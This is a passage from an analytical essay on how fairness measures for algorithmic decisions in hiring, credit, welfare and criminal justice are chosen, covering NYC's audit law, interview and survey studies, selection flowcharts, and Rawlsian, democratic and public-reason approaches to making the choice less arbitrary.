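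The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30 = 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. The ratio measures demographic parity, so it takes no account of who could do the job. It has a practical advantage over error rates, which are hard to calculate because an employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed. However, a well-qualified woman whom the tool wrongly rejects would learn more from an error rate.

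Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and four women, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25. The published audit would contain the first ratio. Someone chose the median as the cutoff, and that choice determines which employers appear fair.

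The city's legislators required an audit, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection worked out the formula. According to CIO Dive, the department produced a first draft in September 2022, held a public hearing in November, revised the draft in December, held a second hearing in January and made further changes before enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The mandate therefore moved the value judgement from employers to lawmakers, and then to officials.

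The rule is an improvement in some respects. Officials had to publish their drafts and listen to objections, which no software company has to do, and employers cannot choose the measure that makes them look best. But a single formula now covers every kind of job, and the regulation has decided against anyone who thinks fairness in hiring means equal error rates for qualified applicants. The rule also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, and readers must judge that result for themselves.

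Employers also initially decide whether the law covers their tool, a choice that may matter more. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report does not show whether the employer broke the law, used no such tool or decided that its tool fell outside the definition. An employer with an embarrassing ratio has an obvious reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool, so the published ratios are probably better than those of such tools overall.

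The authorities have done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had handled complaints badly and made mistakes in its checks. It had found one problem in a review of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. DLA Piper expected stricter enforcement. The law was still in force in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still pointing to the enforcement gaps the audit had found.

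Enforcement of a legal standard can also weaken when the government changes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge a rule for harming one group more than another, even without proof of intent. As a result, employers now face less federal pressure over the gaps that New York's ratio measures.

### Unwritten motives and unrecorded cases

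Nobody in these four cases wrote down a wish to exclude a group, but this is weak evidence that nobody had one, because people rarely record such a wish. Nozick defines second-level bias by motive, so the records cannot show whether it applies. They do show that some choices had alternatives, which is relevant to whether those choices were arbitrary. The developer of the health care system could have predicted illness, as it later did, and Broward County could have used the women's version of COMPAS.

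Even Amsterdam's unusually full documents give only the reasons officials were prepared to defend in public. These reasons are good and may well be the real ones. Dated meeting minutes showing that the team chose the false positive share before it saw any results by nationality would be stronger evidence than the stated reasons.

It is even harder to say how typical the cases are. ProPublica chose Broward County because it was large and Florida has strong open-records laws. Lighthouse Reports had fought for over a year for similar material elsewhere, but Amsterdam provided its files at once. Lighthouse thinks the city was forthcoming because it had tried so hard to be fair. Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its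 model for bias, so neither had a fairness measure for anyone to examine.

Scandals also leave records. Michigan wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and the Dutch tax authorities' pursuit of nearly 35,000 parents over child care benefits brought down a government. The cases researchers can study therefore probably over-represent both conscientious organisations and disastrous ones. A system that harms a few hundred people a year under a standard copied from an earlier project could run for a long time without falling into either group.

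## Interviews and surveys: which measures people choose, and why

Records of deployed systems mostly show what officials and companies chose. Researchers have to use interviews or surveys to find out what the people being judged would choose and how developers make such choices from day to day.

### A credit system and eight measures

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 30 people with no training in AI to decide how to measure a credit model's fairness, a job that experts usually do. The participants were mostly in their twenties, and the researchers spent nearly two hours with each. The model sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks and was built on 1,000 cases from a German data set. After examining it, participants picked the features, such as gender or age, on which they did not want the model to discriminate. They then chose a fairness measure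 for each feature and set the largest gap they would accept. The software offered eight measures and let participants define another.

Four participants mainly cared whether the model used the right information to judge who could afford a loan. Luo, Nakao and colleagues left them out of the analysis, because they were studying how people judge outcomes. The other 26 produced 128 pairs of a feature and a measure:

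| Measure | What has to match | Times chosen |
|---|---|---:|
| Counterfactual fairness | One person's result before and after changing only the feature in question | 31 |
| Custom measure | Whatever the participant specified | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rates among people with good credit | 20 |
| Conditional demographic parity | Approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as the size of the loan | 18 |
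| Consistency | The results of similar people | 18 |
| Equalized odds | Approval rates among people with good credit, and among people with bad credit | 10 |
| Equal predictive value, or equal approval rates among people with bad credit | | 3 |
| Demographic parity | Approval rates among all applicants | 0 |

Only six of the 26 participants used one approach for every feature. The others used between two and four measures each. One participant chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional demographic parity for gender and a custom measure for loan purpose. Most also considered features that the law does not protect. Fifteen wanted to check whether the model discriminated against people who had not registered a telephone number.

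At most three of the 128 choices were for equal predictive value alone, although Northpointe used it to defend COMPAS, DWP reports it, and Hinsch considers it the only requirement of procedural fairness. These participants were thinking about loan applicants, and a reliable label is less useful to an applicant than to the official who reads it.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues contrast demographic parity's score of zero with its popularity among experts. But the participants did not reject all comparisons of approval rates, since they chose the conditional version of demographic parity 18 times. They may have objected only to comparing people whose finances differ. The software also described each measure's strengths and limitations, and reading about the limitations of demographic parity could have put people off it before they had thought about it themselves.

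The participants set strict limits. On average, they would accept a gap of 3.2% in equalized odds between foreign workers and others, whereas experts commonly allow 10% or 20%. The participants did not have to give up any accuracy for a smaller gap. A limit of 3% would also be unreliable for small groups among the 200 applicants in the test data.

### Forty-seven criteria of their own

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, used the same credit data but let 18 participants build their own tests. The researchers first asked what fairness meant to them, then showed them cards explaining the eight measures, and then helped them turn their ideas into something a computer could check. The participants created 47 criteria:

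| Type of criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| An existing outcome measure, unchanged | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing outcome measures combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome measure | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about procedure | 18 | 12 |

Ten of the 18 procedural rules banned the model from using certain information, such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone. The other eight concerned how much weight the model should give each item. One participant wanted it to give the most weight to credit history, some to savings, and none to gender or age.

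The usual outcome measures take no account of the information a model uses. A bank could approve equal shares of men and women with good credit and still count a missing telephone number against applicants of either sex. Equal approval rates would not address the complaint of an applicant who thinks her telephone is irrelevant.

The count of six new outcome measures probably overstates how much the cards lacked. Three of the six are the model's overall false negative rate, the share of people with good credit whom it rates as bad. Experts routinely use this rate, but the cards did not include it. It also doesn't compare groups, so a model could do well on it while making most of its mistakes about women. Some of the unchanged measures were unusual only in the groups compared. One participant applied equal opportunity to unskilled workers, and 13 of the 15 criteria of this type concerned features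 the law does not protect.

The two studies agree more closely than appears from their tables. *I think this is fair* defines counterfactual fairness as a test that changes one feature and holds everything else fixed, so any model that ignores gender automatically passes the test for gender. The most popular measure in the first study and the most common rule in the second are therefore nearly the same requirement, that the model should not use irrelevant facts about a person. Hardt and colleagues' objection to hiding group membership applies to both, since a model that never receives gender may still refuse women with good credit more often than men with good credit.

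Some participants seem to have wanted protection against both problems. Two of them required a system to satisfy both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. Suppose a bank ignores gender and finds that it approves 60% of men and 50% of women. It could lower the threshold for women until the rates matched, but it would then approve some women it would have rejected if it had recorded them as men, which violates counterfactual fairness. To satisfy both measures, the bank would have to find inputs that happened to produce equal rates when it applied the same rule to everyone. Participants could combine the measures without learning how rarely a real system would satisfy both.

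### How far the menu shapes the choice

In the first study, only seven of the 30 participants brought up which information the model should use. In the second, 12 of 18 wrote rules about it, probably encouraged by the later software's section for procedural rules. But some participants went beyond the software's options. They wanted to ban the use of a feature, which the software could not express, so they had to explain the ban to the researchers.

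The number of measures on offer may also affect people's choices. Luo, Nakao and colleagues cite an earlier study on predicting child maltreatment, in which participants had only three group measures to choose from and tended to keep the same one for every feature.

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, tested how presentation affects people's choice of measure. In a Zurich laboratory in 2024, they asked 109 people with scientific or technical backgrounds to judge an agency that gives job coaching to Black and white job seekers. About half chose one of four measures from a list. For the others, the measure followed from their answers to two questions like those in Baumann and colleagues' formula: who benefits from coaching, and whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find a job afterwards.

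| Share that has to be equal across groups | Chose from a list | Answered questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct predictions (accuracy) | 19 | 6 |
| Job seekers who get coaching (demographic parity) | 14 | 8 |
| People who get coaching, among those it would help find a job (equal opportunity) | 17 | 31 |
| Job seekers who get coaching and then find a job | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 54 | 55 |

The share choosing equal opportunity rose from 31% to 56%. Three of the six ways to answer the two questions led to equal opportunity, so people who answered at random would have ended up there half the time. The results as a whole are statistically indistinguishable from random answers. Whether participants thought carefully and disagreed or had no firm view, the way the researchers arranged the questions could have produced the shift. The figures therefore do not establish Kandul and colleagues' conclusion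 that guidance helps people make more informed choices.

The measure people chose also affected how fair they thought the agency was. After calculating the figures for white and Black job seekers, participants who had chosen accuracy rated the agency's decisions 4.2 out of 7 for fairness, while those who had chosen demographic parity rated the same decisions 2.95. The model's accuracy was fairly similar for the two groups, at 77% for white and 72% for Black job seekers, but it gave coaching to 88% of white and 67% of Black job seekers.

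Earlier studies that Kandul and colleagues review had conflicting results. In a study on predicting crime and cancer, most people's choices fitted demographic parity. In one on bail, a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates. In one on screening job candidates, people considered equal opportunity and equalized odds fairer than demographic parity. The studies differed in both subject and method, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from the type of decision and how much from the way people were questioned. The score of zero in the credit study is therefore weak evidence that the public dislikes demographic parity.

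### Politics, group membership and personal stake

Larger surveys can compare groups of respondents, which a study of 18 or 26 people cannot do reliably. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, an early example from 2020, asked 329 people which information a bail algorithm could fairly use and found that their answers were associated with their political views.

*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a political divide over outcomes as well. In August 2023, the researchers asked 1,975 American adults to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or health care. One ignored group membership and was more accurate, while the other reduced the gap between groups but was less accurate. Each person made 12 choices, with randomly varied details.

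Respondents chose the algorithm with the smaller gap in 53.5% of cases. Democrats tended to prefer it, while Republicans tended to prefer the more accurate one. Gender and beliefs about social justice also predicted people's choices. Support for the more equal algorithm fell sharply as its accuracy dropped relative to the other's, and rose when the other algorithm put a group at a larger disadvantage. People who demand a gap of 3% when accuracy isn't affected might therefore accept a larger one if reducing the gap meant more mistakes.

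Some of the choices were harder than they looked, because the more equal algorithm could make more mistakes about women. In one version, the first algorithm was 90% accurate but 20% more likely to misjudge women than men, and the more equal one was 80% accurate. If half the applicants were women, the first would misjudge about 9% of men and 11% of women. If the second made mistakes equally often about both, it would misjudge 20% of each. A respondent who chose it to help women would have nearly doubled the mistakes made about them. If the 20% meant percentage points, the choice still would not help women, because their error rate would be 20% under either algorithm. The survey does not show how many people noticed this, or how many would have accepted it for the sake of equality.

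A majority of 53.5% cannot establish that the more equal algorithm is right. A sample with more Republicans might have preferred the other one, but the applicants' claims to fair treatment would have been the same. The survey does show that people disagree, so a bank cannot defend its choice by saying that everyone agrees with it.

There is less evidence on whether people choose measures that favour themselves. Earlier research cited by Luo, Nakao and colleagues found that people consider a system fairer when it decides in their favour. To avoid this effect, neither credit study told participants how the model would rate them. Even so, five of the 18 people in the second study, including an immigrant who had been refused before, drew on their own disadvantages. Thirteen imagined themselves in other people's positions, and some did both.

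Johnson and Zhang (2025) surveyed parents, who had a more direct interest, about how schools should allocate resources. Overall, the parents rated algorithms as fairer than traditional methods such as counsellors' judgement and lotteries, though they were markedly divided. But they compared ways of making the decision, not fairness measures. A better test would tell randomly chosen participants that the bank had refused them before asking them to choose a fairness measure.

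### How practitioners choose

*Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) used interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267 to study what developers needed. Its authors believed it was the first systematic study of the subject. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) examined how practitioners assess fairness and found that business considerations often drive their decisions.

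Two newer studies describe in more detail how people choose a measure for recommender systems, which select items to show people, such as jobs, products or videos. Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, interviewed 11 practitioners at seven large technology companies in 2022. Most began a project with measures from earlier projects, or with what one of them called "intuition-based" measures. They rarely drew on published research. One admitted that they hadn't had time to search the literature seriously.

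This fits Franke's expectation that people often settle on a standard by reusing what they already have. But in a typical project, the practitioners eventually devised more than five new measures, as testing revealed problems they had not foreseen. Habit therefore seems to explain the measures they started with better than the ones they added later. Half of them also had trouble reusing old measures that nobody had documented properly.

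Legal staff told the practitioners at the start which information they could not use. A separate fairness team usually gave its views only after the system had gone live for testing, and most of the practitioners could decide whether to act on those views. One said that their team would normally just remove a feature if asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. An objection to the measure itself could easily require such a discussion.

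*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 specialists from universities and industry. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025) describes the interviews more fully. Many of the specialists knew of better measures than the ones they used, but settled for satisfactory ones because they lacked time, data or authority. Some chose simple measures because executives could understand them and were more likely to approve the work. Others had no say because a product manager or someone more senior had already defined what would count as fair.

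The practitioners interviewed seldom asked users. One said the company considered this too great a risk to its public image, even if users signed confidentiality agreements. Instead, some teams looked for problems in social media posts and customer service complaints. This helps people who complain, but a group that rarely complains could be treated badly for a long time before anyone chose a measure that would reveal it.

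Software can narrow the choice further. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced how developers had built the American rule of thumb for hiring into popular fairness toolkits without its legal qualifications. A developer elsewhere may adopt the limit of 0.8 because the program displays it. Kandul and colleagues also report that earlier interviews and surveys found practitioners overwhelmed by the number of measures in toolkits, with little guidance on choosing among them. A default is most tempting in that situation, though none of these studies tested whether changing a toolkit's default would change what developers do.

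Mouser (2025) observes in *Valuation Pipelines in AI* that researchers spend little time deciding which measures to use, and that some measures have spread for "socially random reasons", as researchers copy popular papers and try to beat their results. This is one philosopher's observation, not a survey, but if it is right, it would help explain how a measure becomes standard before anyone has argued for it.

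The interviews support only part of Franke's account. Reused measures and software defaults are the kind of unexamined choice he had in mind. But a specialist who picks a simple measure to win over an executive has thought about the alternatives, even if the reason has little to do with what users are owed. Both choices count as second-level arbitrariness if nobody meant to exclude anyone, but they need different remedies. Showing other measures to a developer who reused one or kept the default might be enough, whereas the specialist already knows about them and needs more time, better data or a manager who will listen.

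## Whether the choice can be neutral, or only less arbitrary

A specialist with more time, better data and a manager who listened could choose a fairness measure more carefully, but whether her choice could be neutral depends on what "neutral" means. A neutral choice could be one that involves no value judgement, one that isn't intended to exclude a group, one that people with different moral views could accept, or one made after weighing every relevant standard.

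### Which kinds of neutrality are attainable

No choice of fairness measure is free of value judgement, because every measure rests on an assumption about who has a claim to what. Basing a decision on cost does not avoid such judgements. In 2016 Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to decide which American neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, considers this unjust because it perpetuates past racial inequality. The opposing view, that a delivery company is not responsible for correcting history, is also a value judgement.

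An agency could instead draw lots among the measures, which would resemble Nozick's benchmark of a random sample. But someone would have to decide which measures to enter in the draw. If three of the four entries are versions of predictive value and the other is equal error rates, predictive value has a 75% chance of being chosen.

An organisation can choose a fairness measure without wishing to exclude a group, and probably most do, but this does not achieve much. The Toronto school boards presumably had no such wish when they sorted children by surname.

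Weighing every relevant standard is impossible. Eight measures, nine protected characteristics and a choice between differences and ratios give 144 tests, before anyone has combined two characteristics or set a limit. Nozick observed that nobody seeks out all the possible reasons impartially and gives them equal weight. Franke recalls Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, who perceives and remembers everything. Funes can hardly think, because thinking requires leaving details out, and an agency that tried to weigh every standard would likewise never pay a claim.

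People with different moral views can sometimes accept the same choice of fairness measure. Several proposals are meant to achieve this, or at least to provide a procedure that people on all sides could use.

### Choosing how to choose

Suppose the benefit agency cannot decide between equal false positive rates and equal predictive values, so it asks a panel of experts. A claimant may ask why it chose experts rather than claimants. If the agency answers that experts understand statistics, it has applied another standard, that statistical knowledge matters most here, which she can also question. The agency can keep giving reasons forever, return to one it has already given, or stop at one it does not defend. A rule for choosing standards is itself a standard, so people can choose it for a biased reason or for no good reason.

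Choices outside fairness face the same regress. A doctor who buys a thermometer relies on some standard for thermometers, but nobody worries about where that standard came from, because every sensible one would favour much the same thermometers. The point at which the reasons stop matters only if other reasonable stopping points would lead to different choices. Ferrara gives grounds for expecting that they will when people choose a fairness measure. The way people look for, express and formalise their objectives affects which measure they choose, which Ferrara calls an instance of the framing effect.

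### Two flowcharts and one prediction

One direct test of neutrality is to apply two selection guides to the same case. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, present the Fairness Compass, a decision tree they developed at the insurer AXA. Its first question is whether a law or policy aims to help an underprivileged group. If so, the tree leads to selecting either an equal share of each group or an equal number from each, and the two can differ a good deal. If ten women and two men apply for a job and the employer interviews two of each, every man gets an interview but only one woman in five does.

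If there is no such policy, the user has to say whether the measure should reflect differences in base rates. In Ruf and Detyniecki's example, a fair diagnostic tool for breast cancer should reflect the difference between women and men, because 99% of cases occur in women. A gap in university admission exam results may instead come from unequal opportunities, and a university might want to correct it. Later questions concern how reliable the recorded outcomes are and which mistakes matter most.

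Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness*, built a flowchart from twelve criteria. Like the Compass, it includes a choice between precision, which is another name for positive predictive value, and recall, the share of people with the property whom the system flags. The two guides lead to different measures for a tool that predicts reoffending:

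| Guide and answers | Measure |
|---|---|
| Compass, if the user trusts the arrest records and regards the prediction as punitive | Equal predictive values, or calibration |
| Compass, if the user does not trust the records | Demographic parity, perhaps among people who are alike in some legitimate way |
| Barr and colleagues' own worked example | Equal success in each group at ranking reoffenders above other people |

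The disagreement comes partly from the choice between precision and recall. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest that fairness often requires precision when a prediction leads to punishment, and recall when it leads to help. Barr and colleagues choose recall for predicting reoffending because parole boards use the predictions and mistakes harm society. But releasing a dangerous prisoner and holding a harmless one are both harmful mistakes, so this reason would support precision equally well. Barr and colleagues choose precision for death sentences because a court must be sure that the offender is guilty.

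The flowcharts also reflect one side of disputes that they might be expected to settle. Barr and colleagues report that researchers now widely accept that equalized odds was the wrong measure for COMPAS, but Narayanan and his textbook co-authors consider equal error rates meaningful, at least as a diagnostic. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest precision for insurance fraud, to limit the number of people wrongly suspected. Officials in Amsterdam also wanted to spare people needless investigations, but they rejected comparing the share of flags that were wrong.

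Both teams acknowledge these limits. Ruf and Detyniecki call their fraud case a thought experiment and accept that other answers are possible. Barr and colleagues say that any measure rests on a particular philosophical framework, that their flowchart may be too prescriptive, and that they drew mostly on Western literature. The guides are still useful. In the online Compass, developers can attach a reason to each answer, so a claimant could find the question she would have answered differently.

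### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", nobody could favour her own group. For the benefit agency, people would choose a measure without knowing whether they would belong to group A or group B, or whether they would overclaim. The earlier figures for the two groups give them three options:

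| What is equal in both groups | Honest claimants flagged (of 1,300) | Highest false positive rate in either group | Overclaimers caught (of 700) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predictive value and false negative rate | 140 | 20% | 560 |
| Both error rates | 260 | 20% | 560 |
| Predictive value and false positive rate | 65 | 5% | 260 |

Equal error rates would flag 120 more honest people than the first option without catching more overclaimers or helping group A, so someone who cares only about her own prospects has no reason to choose them. The veil therefore excludes the view that equality between groups is valuable in itself. That view may be wrong, as the levelling-down objection suggests, but a procedure that excludes it from the start is not neutral about it.

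The choice between the other two options depends on who is behind the veil. If only claimants are, they might prefer the third, which flags the fewest honest people. Taxpayers might prefer the first, because the third misses 300 more overclaimers. Franke raised this problem in 2021 in a critique of Rawlsian approaches to algorithmic fairness. He thinks potential victims and taxpayers should have a say as well as defendants, because predictions of reoffending affect them too.

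Franke also questions how cautious the choosers should be. Rawls expected them to make the worst position as good as possible, a rule that would lead a betting program always to advise against betting. He expected this caution because they would be making an irrevocable choice without knowing the odds, with little to gain from gambling and a great deal to lose. Few choices of fairness measure are like that, since an agency can usually change its measure later.

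It can also be hard to say who is worst off. Franke uses the example of a mutual insurer, which its customers own. Suppose, in round numbers, that each customer pays a premium of £50 and some suffer a loss of £1,000. An honest customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refuses ends up £1,050 poorer, £50 worse off than if she had never bought insurance. If she counts as the worst-off person, Rawls's rule would require abolishing the insurance. Franke suggests leaving people like her out of the comparison, so that the rule would allow the insurance, but they are among the people fairness measures are meant to protect.

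Rawls's veil hides probabilities, so people behind it could not use the table to tell a system that wrongly flags 140 people from one that wrongly flags 260. For detailed decisions, Franke prefers a thinner veil proposed by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, which hides who each person will be but not the probabilities.

Franke still thinks the exercise can be useful if its users settle these questions first. Rawls tested his version against firm moral convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, and adjusted the veil and the convictions until they fitted. Franke points out that people's convictions about algorithmic fairness are much less firm, so they are a weaker check on the design of the veil.

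### Letting the public decide

Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that choosing a fairness measure means choosing between competing values, which makes it a political question that people should resolve through democratic communication. Wong recommends accountability for reasonableness, a framework from debates about rationing health care. It requires decision makers to publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and allow appeals. An agency that did this would probably hear objections it had missed, and people whose objections it rejected would at least know the reasons for its choice.

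Democratic procedures also need rules, and the rules can determine the result. Suppose three equally large groups vote on the options in the table. Taxpayers' representatives rank them in the order shown. Equality campaigners put the second option, equal error rates, first, then the third option, then the first. Claimants' representatives want as few wrong flags as possible, so they prefer the third option, then the first, then the second. Two of the three groups prefer the first option to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. If they vote on two options and then on the winner against the remaining one, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the measure.

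Another approach looks for standards that nobody could reasonably reject. In 2018, Binns applied the idea of public reason to algorithms, asking organisations to justify their systems on grounds that reasonable people can share, whatever their religion or moral outlook. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* develops a strict version of this idea. It argues that calling an algorithm biased in a public setting, such as a regulator's guidelines or a campaign, amounts to demanding that someone fix it or limit its use, and that this demand is authoritarian if people could reasonably disagree with it. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it would persist even when both sides reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality. On this view, when reasonable theories conflict, the least demanding one prevails.

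Their main example is an algorithm that detects serious eye damage caused by diabetes. Trained staff detect 90% of cases. The algorithm detects 97% of cases in one ethnic group, M, and 100% in everyone else. People who think inequality is always wrong would object to this, but people who think everyone is entitled only to a decent minimum would not. Because of this disagreement, on this account nobody should publicly call the algorithm biased. If it detected only 89% of cases in group M, using it on that group would fall below the normal standard of care. Egalitarians, utilitarians and even libertarians would then have grounds to object, and the algorithm would count as biased.

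The verdict seems sensible, since withdrawing the first algorithm would mean missing 70 more cases in every 1,000 in group M. But it depends on staff detecting 90% of cases. If they improved to 98%, the 97% algorithm would fall below the standard of care even though it treated everyone as before. Someone therefore has to decide when the standard of care should rise.

The account also sets a lenient standard for harm that begins elsewhere. In a variation, members of group M make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of referrals, because discrimination has left many of them in insecure work and they cannot afford time off for screening. The 97% algorithm would refer more of them, but their share of referrals would fall to 7.1% because it helps other patients more. The authors think people can reasonably disagree about whether the clinic does wrong by using it, since we cannot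 expect a diagnostic tool to correct problems in the job market.

A supporter of equality could reasonably reject the rule that the least demanding view prevails, because it limits what she may demand in public while the hospital goes ahead. An agency that flags honest members of group A four times as often as those of group B also imposes a contested standard on people who never agreed to it. If imposing a contested moral view is authoritarian, the agency seems to owe them a justification too.

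The account probably doesn't determine which of the three options the agency should choose, because each has reasonable defenders. It can identify a system that everyone should condemn, such as the one that detects 89% of cases. It therefore seems possible to be neutral between moral views when setting some minimum standards, but not when choosing among the systems that meet them.

### Reasons that single out a standard

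Nozick's definition allows a way out of the regress. A choice of standards is not biased if the standards are an "objectively justified subset" of the possible ones, even if the selection was not random. For example, a hospital that requires oximeters to read accurately on dark skin does not have to give equal consideration to the opposite policy.

Good reasons seem to rule out some fairness measures but leave more than one. They exclude demographic parity between men and women in breast cancer diagnosis, and any measure an official adopted because of a misprint. Hedden and Hinsch would narrow the list much further, but they disagree about what remains. Nozick's word "subset" allows several standards to be justified at once. But if equal predictive values and equal error rates both belong to the subset, choosing between them still determines whether 120 more honest people come under review.

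Franke concludes that some second-level arbitrariness will always remain. Many standards have something in their favour, and nobody considers them all, so every choice rests on only some of the reasons. He adds that such a choice need not be irrational. Nozick thought that two people who reach opposite conclusions may each have noticed a real reason, and that acting on that reason is at least prima facie rational (rational unless something else counts against it). The COMPAS dispute fits this description, since ProPublica and Northpointe each had a real reason for their measure.

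Prima facie rationality is easy to achieve, though, since a specialist who picks a simple measure because executives will approve it also has a reason for the choice. Franke therefore proposes three ways to make choices less arbitrary.

### Franke's remedies and his use of Nagel

First, people should state which standard they chose and examine the reasons for and against it. Franke thinks this would prevent at least some of the worst mistakes. It would help the developer who accepted a software default without noticing, because she would have to write down a reason and might find that she had none.

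His second remedy is more variety in design teams, including in skills, backgrounds and ethical beliefs. A team with darker-skinned members would have been more likely to notice a faulty oximeter. It might also have suggested a different standard for testing oximeters, so Franke expects this remedy to reduce both levels of arbitrariness. But a varied team can only raise a consideration, and a product manager who has already defined fairness can ignore it.

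The third remedy is competition. Customers can stop buying products that work badly for them, and Franke thinks competition authorities may need to act where the buyer is not the user. Competition could improve soap dispensers and oximeters, but it is less promising for courts and benefit agencies, because a defendant cannot take her case to a court with a better fairness measure. It may even favour the wrong people, since a company that sells risk scores has to please judges, not defendants.

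Franke admits that these remedies would never remove all arbitrariness, but he draws on two ideas from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to argue that they are still worthwhile. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel argued that moral progress is possible because moral truth has to guide people's daily conduct, so it cannot be completely beyond their understanding, as the truth about physics might be. He also thought that people must believe in moral progress to make any. Franke infers that gradual improvements can be meaningful even if nobody reaches a perfect choice.

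The second lesson is that greater detachment does not always bring people closer to the truth. Nagel thought that removing personal perspective from ethics entirely would be a mistake. An honest claimant who objects to being wrongly flagged speaks from her own position, and an agency that discounted her complaint for that reason would miss something important. Franke therefore suggests that removing all arbitrariness may be the wrong goal as well as an impossible one.

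Nagel was a moral realist, meaning he believed there are moral truths to discover. Franke thinks both lessons still hold without that belief, and may even be slightly stronger. He cites J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are objective moral values and held that people have to decide which principles to adopt. If people make morality, there is no correct measure for the agency to discover, but it can still improve its choice by drawing on the convictions people hold after discussing it. Progress then depends on the discussion, and two communities might reach different conclusions.

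### What "less arbitrary" could mean

Franke writes that people can at best approach a completely unbiased state. This claim is hard to interpret if nobody can describe that state. A hospital can check an oximeter against a blood sample, but there is no equivalent check for a fairness measure. Without one, a "less arbitrary" choice might only be one that people have discussed for longer, or one that suits current opinion better.

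The best reply is to compare choices with each other rather than with an ideal. One choice is less arbitrary than another if the people who made it considered all the same alternatives and answered all the same objections as the people who made the other, plus more of each. Franke's example of a reader who knows only the chapter on Kant makes this plausible. If she reads two more chapters, she has considered more theories than before, and we can tell without knowing how long the book is. Similarly, an agency that compares last year's measure with two others and answers the objections to it has made a less arbitrary choice than one that simply reuses it, even if both end up with the same measure.

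The comparison works only in some cases. If one agency considered predictive values and demographic parity, and another considered predictive values and error rates, neither has considered everything the other did. Counting the alternatives would not solve this, because an agency could add 20 absurd ones, such as equal error rates across shoe sizes. Someone has to judge which alternatives are relevant. The agency could reduce its control over that judgement by letting claimants and outside critics propose alternatives, but it would still have to decide whom to invite.

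Deciding whether an objection has been answered also takes judgement. Amsterdam heard the Participation Council's objections to Smart Check, but a fair observer might say the city answered only the one about age. Here too, it would help to ask whether an agency would accept its own answer if the two groups' figures were reversed.

A less arbitrary choice can be a worse one. An agency that wanted to exclude group B could study every measure and every objection to find the measure that excluded the most people in that group. It would have considered more alternatives than a careless agency, but its choice would be second-level discrimination. Franke says that removing bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting rightly. On this reading, "less arbitrary" describes how well people have examined a choice. That is useful to know, and an auditor could partly check it from a dated list of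 alternatives, objections and replies, especially if the agency had registered its plans before seeing the results.

### Whether the algorithm is the right thing to judge

Narayanan thinks much of this debate focuses on the wrong thing. A fairness measure describes the statistical properties of an algorithm, but people experience the decisions of a whole organisation, including its staff, rules and appeals process. He considers it a category error to treat a measure of the algorithm as if it settled whether the organisation's decisions are fair. He would rather ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which people and software make decisions together.

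He gives the example of software for screening job candidates. When journalists tested a video interview tool called Retorio, it gave the same candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool that scored people at random would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, apart from chance variation, and could pass an audit for bias, but the candidates would still have good reason to feel demeaned by it.

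The people who use a score can also create disparities that the score does not contain. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban areas. Within a single county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the risk scores alone would have missed this disparity.

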